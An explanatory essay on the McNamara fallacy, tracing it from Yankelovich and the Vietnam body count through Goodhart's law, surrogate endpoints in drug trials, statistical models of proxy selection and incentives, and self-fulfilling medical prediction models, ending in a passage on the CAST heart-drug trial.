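# The McNamara fallacy in medicine and machine learning: measurable proxies and value-based assessment

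## What the McNamara fallacy is and where the idea comes from

The McNamara fallacy, or quantitative fallacy, is the mistake of basing decisions only on what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or non-existent. It is named after Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company who was US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968 and tried to track the Vietnam War through statistics. The social scientist Daniel Yankelovich coined the phrase in 1971, for an audience of marketing executives. Doctors have since used it to criticize how regulators judge drugs and how managers judge hospitals, and some machine learning researchers have much the same worry about systems that they train and grade on a score. One proposed remedy is value-based assessment, which means judging a treatment, service or algorithm by the worth of its results to the people it affects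 and stating the trade-offs. It is an open question whether this cures the fallacy or only introduces new numbers that people can misuse in the same way.

People usually measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what they care about. Suppose a health service wants fewer people to have strokes. A trial of a new drug could count strokes, which matter to patients directly, but most patients will not have one during the trial, so a clear answer might take years. The designers may record blood pressure instead. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint, a proxy that a clinical trial uses in place of how patients feel, function or survive. The service might also pay clinics a bonus for getting eighty per cent of their patients below a certain pressure. That eighty per cent is a target, a level of a measure that brings reward, penalty or rank. A hospital might train a machine-learning model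 to identify the people most likely to have a stroke, using old records in which a billing code marks those who had one. The code is the label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Each of these uses can be reasonable, but the McNamara fallacy begins when people forget that the proxy is a substitute or decide that the substitution makes no difference.

### Yankelovich's four steps

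Yankelovich gave his speech "The New Odds" to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. The trade magazine *Sales Management* printed the central passage on page 26 of its 15 November issue, according to Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes*. The passage describes four steps, each worse than the last.

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich had no objection to this as far as it goes. Its one weakness is that convenience, rather than importance, has drawn up the list.
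2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Yankelovich called this "artificial and misleading". The two options look like opposites, but in a sum they come to the same thing: to leave a consideration out is to enter it at zero, and zero is as arbitrary as any other figure.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. This is "blindness". The difficulty of measuring a thing depends on the instruments, the budget and the patience of whoever is doing the measuring. Its importance depends on none of these.
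4. Say that what is hard to measure does not exist. This is "suicide". Someone who merely thinks morale unimportant might still change their mind on hearing that it has collapsed. Someone who thinks there is no such thing will not listen to the news.

The error at the second step is easy to miss because the arithmetic is still correct. One cancer drug might add three months of life but leave patients too sick to get out of bed, while another adds two months without this effect. Comparing the drugs only by months of life favours the first, because the sickness is given no weight.

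Yankelovich also gave a one-sentence definition that is broader than the four steps. It covers people who measure only the easy parts of a problem because they find the other parts difficult, as well as people who assume that the other parts do not matter. A manager who knows what the figures omit but relies on them for lack of anything better therefore commits the fallacy too. This is probably the more common case, since few users of a crude metric would deny that it leaves something out.

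The magazine article of November 1971 shows that the passage predates 1972, the year often given for it. *The McNamara Fallacy* (Stavrow), for example, credits it to a 1972 work called "Corporate Priorities". The other records fit the October date. Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, addressed the same club on the same day, and *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a speech that Yankelovich gave there.

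Yankelovich was criticizing a style of management more than any one disaster, such as Vietnam. In his speech, he credits McNamara's method with successes in business and government, which covers both Ford and the Pentagon, and then warns of a danger to many parts of American life, including marketing. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Shapley's book about McNamara describes how he accepted the defence post only on condition that he could run the department as he saw fit.

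The general idea is slightly older than the name. In *Historians' Fallacies*, the historian Fischer (1970) described a "quantitative fallacy", the habit of rating facts as important in proportion to how easily they can be counted. Fischer was concerned with what scholars notice when they write about the past, while Yankelovich was concerned with how managers act.

Neither opposed the use of numbers. Yankelovich founded a research firm and made a career of surveying public attitudes, which other people thought too vague to measure. In a 2000 interview he recalled Senator Moynihan saying that American politics attends to whatever gets measured, and regretting that the country had no social indicators to set beside its economic ones. More measurement would fill that gap. Much of the later argument over the fallacy is about whether more measurement is the right remedy, or whether some things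 call for judgement however good the instruments become.

### Vietnam and the body count

The Vietnam War became the standard illustration of the fallacy. It had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, and American commanders pursued a strategy of attrition, trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after an action, was an obvious proxy for progress under this strategy and became a leading measure of it.

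The reported body counts were too high. Units counted their own kills, and superiors judged officers partly by the totals, so officers had an incentive to round up, guess at the deaths from an air strike, or record dead civilians as enemy fighters. Many guerrillas wore no uniform, so hardly anyone could check. Even an accurate count would have been misleading, because it would have left out morale, political stability and public opinion, which Today in Science History lists as the omissions. On most accounts, these factors decided the war. North Vietnam kept replacing its losses for longer than Americans were willing to fight.

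The best-known story of McNamara's attitude is set in early 1962, when he was listing metrics for following the war. According to the story, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general, told him that the list needed an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, McNamara erased it with a sarcastic remark about measuring it. The story appears in Rufus Phillips's 2008 book *Why Vietnam Matters* and is better treated as a recollection from Lansdale's circle than as a record of the meeting.

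It also fits awkwardly with what came later, because the United States did try to score the loyalty of the countryside. From 1967, under the Hamlet Evaluation System, American advisers graded South Vietnamese hamlets every month, from A for the most secure down to E, with V for a hamlet under Viet Cong control. The grades relied on security and signs of government presence, which advisers could see, and were a much weaker guide to what villagers thought. An adviser might have to rate dozens of hamlets during a one-year tour while speaking little or no Vietnamese. Part of the failure was therefore bad measurement, not just neglect of what seemed unmeasurable. Officials put a number on the intangible and then trusted it, which is the other half of Yankelovich's second step.

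McNamara also did not always defer to data. *Made to Measure?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019) describes Project 100,000, in which McNamara lowered the intelligence and medical standards for military service when the army ran short of men, although there was good evidence for the standards. He is therefore an imperfect example of the fallacy named after him, though "Get the data" is one of the lessons in *The Fog of War*, the 2003 documentary about his life.

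### How the fallacy differs from Goodhart's law

The padding of the body count is an example of Goodhart's law, which writers often conflate with the McNamara fallacy. The law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after a run of disappointments in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks in several countries tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had kept a stable relation to it. In most cases the relation broke down once the quantity became a target. This could happen without anyone cheating, because the earlier relation had held among people who were not under the pressure that the policy created.

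The McNamara fallacy can occur without pressure to meet a target. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) retells a case that Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer published in 2017. They looked in electronic medical records for the factors that best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The stroke label in the records identified people who had access to care, went to a doctor, got the right tests and received a billing code, rather than everyone who had suffered a loss of oxygen to part of the brain. Insurance, time off work, childcare and doctors' biases all affect whether a stroke is recorded. The model had largely learned to recognise people who use a lot of health care.

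A hospital would commit the fallacy here if it took the scores at face value and offered stroke prevention to the people at the top of the list, who already come to the clinic, while passing over those who never come. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not commit it, since they noticed the gap and wrote about it. No patient or doctor in this example was gaming anything.

Goodhart's law and the McNamara fallacy call for different checks and remedies. Comparing a measure before and after someone attached a reward to it can reveal Goodhart's law at work. Finding the McNamara fallacy requires examining what the measure omits, which can be done before anyone acts on the figures. Audits and secrecy make a measure harder to game, but even a tamper-proof billing code records only who went to the doctor. The body count is a vivid but confusing example because it had both problems at once.

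In *Incentivizing performance in health care*, a review and interview study, people who work under performance schemes complained of two separate problems. One was "insensitivity", meaning that measures fail to capture the complexity of care. The other was "measure fixation", where effort goes into meeting the target rather than the objective behind it.

### The term in medicine

The management writer Charles Handy popularised the phrase in his book *The Empty Raincoat*, according to Kelleher's *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry* (2021). In 2009 the *BMJ* published Michael Basler's "Utility of the McNamara fallacy". In cancer research, Christopher Booth and Elizabeth Eisenhauer asked in 2012 whether progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows by a set amount or the patient dies, is meaningful or simply measurable.

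Seamus O'Mahony, a gastroenterologist, extended the criticism from drugs to the running of hospitals. O'Mahony (2017) defines the fallacy as over-reliance on metrics and sums it up as the belief that what one cannot measure is not important. The examples are hospital mortality data, quality assurance and the targets of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). O'Mahony develops the argument in the book *Can Medicine Be Cured?* According to the Dublin Review of Books, the book describes medicine as messy and uncertain, and the fallacy as the delusion that numerical analysis can resolve all of this. The results are crude metrics and arbitrary targets, often set by people who lack a grasp of clinical work, statistics or both. Many of these people come from a managerial culture that expects generic business methods to work on a ward. The metrics come to matter more than the patients, and staff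 who must attend to the figures have less reason to be compassionate. O'Mahony's main example is the hospital mortality ratio, which by this account was based on flawed data and led hospitals to make decisions for the sake of the ratio.

O'Mahony accepts that metrics have a place in medicine, but his argument combines complaints that need separate answers. A better statistic would help if a mortality ratio rests on poor data, but not if the complaint is that compassion can't be measured. If a target displaces kindness, that is an example of Goodhart's law, and the reward needs to change. The book is, as the reviewer says, fiercely polemical. A polemic can show that these harms are possible and that an experienced doctor believes they occur, but not how common they are.

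O'Mahony looks back to an earlier golden age, when consultants at the great teaching hospitals answered to neither managers nor the public. O'Mahony concedes that some abused that freedom, but thinks the medical advances of the period outweighed the abuses. Readers who are less sure of this will see the hospital statistics as a clumsy answer to a real problem, which was that patients had little means of telling a good hospital from a bad one.

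### The same worry in machine learning

Unlike a hospital, which can decide to rely less on its figures, a machine-learning system has nothing else to use. In the usual kind of training, a model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. A cost function, J(θ), turns the model's errors on the training examples into a single number, and training adjusts θ until J(θ) is small. If the label is a billing code for stroke, J(θ) falls as the predictions come to match the codes, and a stroke that no doctor recorded counts as one that never happened. This is Yankelovich's fourth step, and it happens even if nobody believes that the unrecorded strokes didn't occur.

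Thomas and Uminsky base their case on the fact that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition, so the problems metrics cause elsewhere are likely to appear faster. They argue that any metric is only a proxy, that people will game it, that it tends to favour the short term, and that many online metrics record what people do in environments designed to be addictive. One of their examples is YouTube, where Google treated hours watched as a sign of how happy people were with the videos. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, says that this favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who have learned to distrust all other media stay on YouTube. Another example is the essay-grading software used in at least 22 American states, which grades mainly on such things as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. It gives high scores to computer-generated gibberish that contains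 enough sophisticated words.

These failures are real, but Thomas and Uminsky picked them because they were failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often a metric serves its purpose. The argument from definition also doesn't show that making a measure a target will cause trouble. A thermostat does this too, and most thermostats work because the temperature near the sensor is close to what the people in the room want. The trouble depends on how far the proxy diverges from the goal under pressure, which the definition of training doesn't settle.

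Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without reducing them to one score, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system will affect most. This advice suits a committee deciding whether to use a model, but it is harder to follow during training, where the cost function must produce a single number. Someone must then decide how much weight to give each metric, and may be tempted to make the numbers up, as Yankelovich feared.

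## The theory of when a proxy can replace what matters

The harm a proxy does depends on how far it departs from the goal once someone acts on it. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked out when proxies depart from the goal in four situations: a trial that records a marker instead of waiting for deaths, a choice among many options by their scores, a worker who earns a bonus for one task out of several, and a forecast that guides treatment. Their assumptions are much simpler than the conditions in any real clinic, but they help explain why some proxies work and others fail.

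### Prentice's criteria for a surrogate

In the 1980s, trial designers used the term "surrogate endpoint" loosely. One definition covered anything a trial measured instead of the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter one. A trial normally tests a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatments do not differ. For Prentice, a measure is a surrogate only if a test of the null hypothesis on that measure is also a valid test of the null hypothesis on the true endpoint.

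Researchers usually turn this into four conditions, which *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists in roughly this form:

1. The treatment affects the true endpoint.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true endpoint depends on the surrogate, so that patients with different values of it face different risks.
4. Once we know a patient's surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the true endpoint.

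Condition 4 is the most demanding, because it requires the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint to pass through the marker. If that endpoint is death, two patients with the same marker history must have the same death rate, whichever treatment they received. In symbols, λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S), where λ is the death rate at time t, S is the history of the marker up to then and x is the treatment.

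An example shows why conditions 1 to 3 are not enough. Suppose half of untreated patients have a poor value of some marker and a 20% risk of death, while the other half have a good value and a 10% risk. A drug moves 20 patients in every 100 from the poor group to the good one. It also has a toxic effect, unrelated to the marker, that kills 4 in every 100.

| Per 100 patients | Poor marker | Good marker | Deaths |
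|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 50 patients, 20% die | 50 patients, 10% die | 15 |
| Drug, if it acted only through the marker | 30 patients, 20% die | 70 patients, 10% die | 13 |
| Drug, with its toxic effect | 30 patients, 24% die | 70 patients, 14% die | 17 |

The better marker values prevent 2 deaths, but the drug's toxicity causes 4, so deaths rise by 2. Yet the drug improves the marker, and patients with a good marker do better than patients with a bad one, whether or not they take the drug. Only condition 4 fails, because patients with a good marker have a 10% risk of death without the drug and a 14% risk with it. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). The next section describes the best-known case, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but raised the death rate.

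Harm can also come through the marker itself. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients with high blood pressure would die without treatment. A drug brings 70 of the patients to a normal pressure, where the risk of death is 5%, but lowers the pressure of the other 30 so far that their risk is 30%. Average pressure has fallen, but expected deaths have risen from 10 to 12.5. Risk here depends only on blood pressure, so condition 4 holds exactly. Prentice's definition does not exclude this case, because a valid test of whether two treatments differ need not show which one is better.

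A surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's examples, blood pressure might serve for comparing two drugs that lower it, but hardly for comparing two cholesterol drugs. Smoking history might serve in a trial of anti-smoking education, but not in a trial of a pill to prevent lung cancer.

Even a sensible proxy may not meet the conditions. Prentice considered whether trials of breast screening could count advanced cancers instead of deaths from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that cancers outside it carried almost no risk, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer died at the same rate whether or not they had been screened. There may be no definition that satisfies both requirements.

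More generally, condition 4 is hard to confirm because finding no difference in death rates between treated and untreated patients with the same marker value is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a small trial. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

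### Correlation across patients and across trials

The more common approach today is statistical and needs many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of surrogacy. Patient-level surrogacy means that patients with a better marker live longer, which any good set of records can show. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments that improve the marker more also improve survival more. To test for trial-level surrogacy, researchers estimate the effects of treatment on the marker and on survival in each of a set of randomised trials, then measure how well the effect on the marker predicts the effect on survival. The result is reported as R², the share of the variation in survival effects that the marker effects account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

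Patients with operable breast cancer often receive drugs before surgery. If a pathologist then finds no remaining invasive tumour, the patient has had a "pathological complete response". In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, which Buyse and colleagues discuss, these patients went on to have relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Across trials, however, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these events (R² = 0.03). Critics objected that 12 trials are few and that they compared very different treatments. The 95% confidence interval for R² does run up to 0.25, but even at that value the response rate would be a poor basis for approving a drug.

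Other surrogates predict outcomes much better. In eight trials with 21,480 patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer, disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, predicted overall survival with a patient-level correlation of 0.90 and a trial-level R² of 0.85. A fifth of the patients had relapsed or died after about 6 years, while it took about 13 years for a fifth to die. A good surrogate could therefore halve the wait for an answer, and critics of surrogates should count that benefit.

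Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a marker can predict survival in patients while changes in it do not. First, the treatment may affect survival by another route, as in the example above. Second, some underlying factor may drive both the marker and survival. A mild cancer, for example, may shrink easily and also kill slowly, in which case shrinking it further need not help. Third, doctors may react to the marker by giving stronger treatment to patients who lack a complete response. If those patients then catch up, the difference in survival between the original treatments disappears, and the marker may perform badly across trials even though it lies on the causal path to survival.

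This last mechanism means that a surrogate can go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.98 in 10 trials with 1,744 patients, run when the only second-line treatments were based on fluorouracil. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, it was 0.46. Better treatments after progression are a likely reason, since they can make survival depend more on what happens later.

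Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, point out that the trials used to validate a surrogate have already recorded the true outcome, so nobody needs the surrogate there. Their method therefore estimates the probability that the paradox will occur in the next trial, which records only the surrogate. It treats the curve that links surrogate to outcome in each past trial as a random variation on an average curve, draws hundreds of plausible curves for the new trial, and counts how many of them imply that the treatment is harmful.

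This is more useful than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", but it assumes that the new trial varies from the average in the same way as the old ones. If a drug with a new mechanism has a toxic effect unlike any in the earlier trials, the simulated curves will not include it. The opposite error gets less attention. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes that a treatment can help patients without improving the surrogate, and a company that watches only the surrogate may abandon the treatment.

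### Choosing the option with the best score

A trial usually compares a few treatments, but managers and engineers often choose from many options by score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this with a simple equation:

M = G + error

G is the true value of an option and M is the score that people see. The question is what happens to G when someone picks the option with the highest M.

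Suppose a hospital group is choosing among 1,000 ways of running a clinic. Across these options, G follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have the same distribution and are independent of G. If managers could see G, they would choose an option with a G of about 3.2 on average. They see only M, which is more spread out, so the top score is about 4.6 on average. Half of the variation in M comes from G and half from error, so the chosen option's expected G is half its score, or about 2.3.

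The managers expected 4.6 and will be disappointed, but they have done much better than the 0 they would get on average by choosing at random. In this setting, however many options there are, the gain from choosing by M is the gain from choosing by G multiplied by the correlation between the two, which here is 0.71. With a million options, choosing by M would gain about 3.4 and choosing by G about 4.9.

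The score is a much weaker guide among the top-scoring options. The correlation of 0.71 falls to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score and to about 0.25 among the top 0.1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors it approaches zero as the top group narrows, but extremely slowly. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill, but among very tall people the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. M is no longer a good measure among the top options, much as Goodhart's law predicts, but choosing by M was still the right decision.

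The same model gives some support to Thomas and Uminsky's advice to use several metrics. If the managers average two scores whose errors are unrelated, the expected G of the top option rises from 2.3 to 2.6. But averaging doesn't remove a flaw that both scores share, such as a dependence on who goes to the doctor.

### Why the size of rare errors matters

The reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are still rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Wealth has a heavy tail but height does not, since nobody is a thousand times as tall as the average person.

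In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, G lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so the chance of an error larger than x is inversely proportional to a fixed power of x. Suppose that power is 2.5, one of the values they plot, and only options with M above 10 are selected. A perfect option (G = 1) then needs an error above 9, and a worthless one (G = 0) needs an error above 10. This makes the perfect option only 1.3 times as likely to be selected, or 1.03 times as likely if the threshold is 100. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the perfect option would be more than 10,000 times as likely to be selected at a threshold of 10.

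The options that clear a very high bar are therefore almost a random sample, distinguished mainly by their huge errors. As the bar rises, the expected G at first increases, then falls sharply back to what it would be with no selection. During the fall, M and G can even be negatively correlated among the options that clear the bar, because a worthless option needs a larger error to clear it, and under a power law larger errors tend to overshoot by more. In the example with a bar of 10, worthless options that clear it score 16.7 on average, and perfect ones score 16.

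El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between M and G across all options is 0.9, keeping much less than the top half becomes counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few proxies in medicine come anywhere near 0.99.

However, the rule applies when G has a ceiling and the error does not. When G also has a heavy tail, the result depends on how the two tails compare. If the error has the thinner tail, M becomes an excellent guide among the highest scores, because an enormous score probably reflects an enormous G. Even in one case where the error had the thicker tail, harm appeared only when the selection reached about one option in four million. A venture fund looking for one extraordinary company is therefore in a different position from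 a health service choosing among fairly similar clinics.

Errors that depend on G can do worse than cancel the gain. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 clinics have a G between 0 and 5 and errors no larger than 1, so none of them scores above 6. The other ten are very bad, with a G of −10, and their records are so unreliable that their errors are either +20 or −20 with equal probability. About five of them will score 10 and rank highest. Keeping the top half of all clinics by score still raises the average G, from about 2.4 to roughly 3.5, but picking the clinic with the highest score gives a G of −10 almost every time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version, in which G falls without limit as selection becomes stricter, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G. Only the heaviness of the error's tail varies, and it is greatest for the worst options.

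They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes shift towards what they have already been shown. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure and users' true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored best on the designers' measure had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. This is a toy model with numbers chosen by hand, but it shows that choosing the version with the best measured result can give a poor outcome even when the overall correlation is 0.8.

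*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) names these outcomes. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation among the finalists disappears while G still rises to its maximum, as with the 1,000 normally distributed options. It is weak if G stays some way below its maximum, and strong if G falls to its minimum. In the 2024 paper, "strong" meant only that the correlation among the finalists became negative. The 2025 paper shows that the benign result still holds under some dependence between G and a normally distributed error, provided that G varies more than the error.

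In their heavy-tailed example, selecting for high M surprisingly leaves G lower when the tail is lighter. G averages 1 before selection, and low values of G go with large errors. Among options with M above a high bar m, the expected G is about 1/m raised to a power, which is larger when the tail is lighter. For a bar of 100, the expected G is about 0.0001 if the power is 2, and about 0.000001 if the tail is lighter and the power is 3. A heavy tail is therefore not a reliable measure of danger by itself, because it also matters which options have the large errors.

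### Paying people for the task that can be measured

The options in these models do not react to the score, but people do. If a hospital pays nurses for each completed form, the nurses will probably complete more forms and spend less time on other work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer offers a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. The worker dislikes risk and divides effort among several tasks, and the burden of that effort depends on the whole combination. The employer can measure performance on some tasks only with error and cannot measure it on others.

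A hypothetical doctor is willing to work 10 hours without a bonus and does not mind how the hours are divided. Some go on recording and treating blood pressure, which the clinic can measure, and the rest on listening to patients, which it can't. Both are essential, so we can model the benefit to patients as the product of the hours spent on each. On a fixed salary the doctor is happy to split the time evenly, and the benefit is 5 × 5 = 25. A bonus for the blood pressure work makes it worthwhile to spend every hour on that. Even if the doctor now works 12 hours, so that the clinic pays more and gets more work, the benefit to patients falls to 12 × 0 = 0.

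Most jobs are less extreme. For one measured and one unmeasured task, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus can be written as:

bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the error in the measure, and k is how quickly extra measured effort becomes burdensome to the worker. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, d is 0.5 and the measure has no error, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If B₂ is 2 instead, the best bonus is zero. Above 2, it is negative, which means the employer should discourage the measured task.

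Weak incentives are therefore best when the unmeasured work is valuable and competes strongly for the same hours. They are also best when the measure is so noisy that a bonus mostly rewards luck, because a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay for accepting the risk. Strong incentives make more sense when a job has a single measurable task, or when doing the measured task makes the other one easier (d is negative). An employer can sometimes arrange this by giving the measurable tasks to one person with a bonus and the rest to another on a salary. This is a practical alternative to keeping or abolishing a target, though it would be hard to split one consultation between two doctors.

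The argument for a flat salary depends on what people do without a bonus. The doctor in the example worked 10 useful hours on a flat salary. A doctor who would do nothing without a bonus produces no benefit under either pay scheme, so the argument no longer holds. Disagreements about performance pay in medicine are often about how doctors would behave on a flat salary, and a model cannot settle them.

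The measured effort in this model is real work, but rewarding a measure can also encourage effort that doesn't serve the goal. Manheim describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions part of the grade. Students will then ask questions just to raise their grades, including some that interfere with learning. The reward draws effort away from other things and also damages the link between the measure and the goal.

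### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A prediction model can be harmful even if nobody is selected by an erroneous score or paid to improve it. Hospitals use such models to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of surviving for six months, and commonly judge them by the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's AUC can stay the same or improve while using the model leads to more deaths.

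In their hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre decides to reserve it for patients with the longest expected survival, reasoning that the side effects are easier to justify for them. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts poor survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit and giving it to those who do not.

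The paper gives no survival figures for this case, but invented ones can illustrate the result. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive if all receive it and 20 if none do.

| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | All survivors | AUC |
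|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone has radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 | 0.71 |

When a model divides patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in a preprint of the paper. Here, these are the share of survivors who had a good forecast and the share of those who died who had a poor one. Both were 60% before the change, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, 60 of 80 survivors had a good forecast and 80 of the 120 people who died had a poor one, which gives an AUC of 0.71. The model appears to perform better because the 20 additional people who died all had a poor forecast.

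A model can also improve outcomes while its measured accuracy falls. Suppose that, without a preventive drug, 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. A model identifies the high-risk group, and doctors give them the drug, which lowers their risk to 15%. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups are now harder to tell apart. A hospital that withdraws models when their accuracy declines would withdraw this model even though it helps prevent heart attacks.

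Calibration, the other common check, does not solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, the forecast for fast-growing tumours was 40% and only 20% now survive, so a careful hospital would notice that something had changed. But the model would also become miscalibrated if it had improved survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed treatment in any way that mattered. If the hospital retrains the model on its new records, the forecast becomes 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated again, but the patients still go without radiotherapy.

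The proofs cover only the case where there is one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the new rule depends on a cut-off, and the mix of patients stays the same. Simulations within those limits, using a range of values, produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without needing extreme treatment effects. In practice, doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid treatment that they expect to be futile. The treatment may indeed be futile for such patients, so the scores are not necessarily harmful, but we cannot tell from their accuracy whether they are. The most direct test is a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model and compares how their patients fare with the patients of other doctors.

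### How often real proxies meet these conditions

The mathematics does not show what share of real markers, scores and bonuses go wrong. The trial-level R² values of 0.03 and 0.85 in breast cancer show that surrogates vary widely, but Buyse and colleagues chose them as contrasting examples, so they don't show what is typical. Majka and El-Mhamdi observe that people in real settings have access to neither the goal nor the error, and call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

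Tails are particularly hard to study because ordinary data contain few extreme cases. In a validation study of 1,000 cases, an error that occurs once in 100,000 cases will probably not appear at all, and the proxy may look reliable. Someone who then searches a million options for the highest score is likely to find several such errors at the top. Ordinary data can also miss failures of the other conditions. A marker cannot reveal a toxic effect that bypasses it, and a record of measured work does not show what staff would have done without the bonus. To detect these failures, researchers have to measure the goal itself after people have begun to act on the proxy, which brings back the cost and delay that the proxy was meant to avoid.

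## Drug trials and approvals based on surrogate endpoints

In the late 1980s, the US government funded a trial that counted deaths among people taking heart drugs that doctors already prescribed because of their effect on a marker. The trial became the best-known example of a surrogate endpoint failing. Other surrogates have since failed in similar ways, and some have held up well. Regulators have approved hundreds of cancer drugs based on surrogates of both kinds.

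### Extra heartbeats and the CAST trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled. The usual account of the danger, given in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, is that extra beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, where the heart quivers instead of pumping. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress the beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

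*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the official trial record, reports that 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, about half of them suddenly. The evidence that rhythm drugs could prevent deaths was thin. Beta-blockers had reduced deaths, but they do more than steady the rhythm. No trial of another rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit, though most were small and did not select patients with frequent extra heartbeats. A pilot study of 500 patients, which began in 1982, established that doctors could find drugs to suppress the extra beats and that patients would keep taking them, but it was too small to show whether the drugs helped patients live longer.

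Doctors prescribed the drugs widely before knowing whether they saved lives. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes how two of them, encainide and flecainide, became popular for suppressing benign extra beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening rhythms and, at the doctor's discretion, for milder ones that caused symptoms. Advertisements in medical journals played down the risk that the drugs could themselves disturb the heart's rhythm. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

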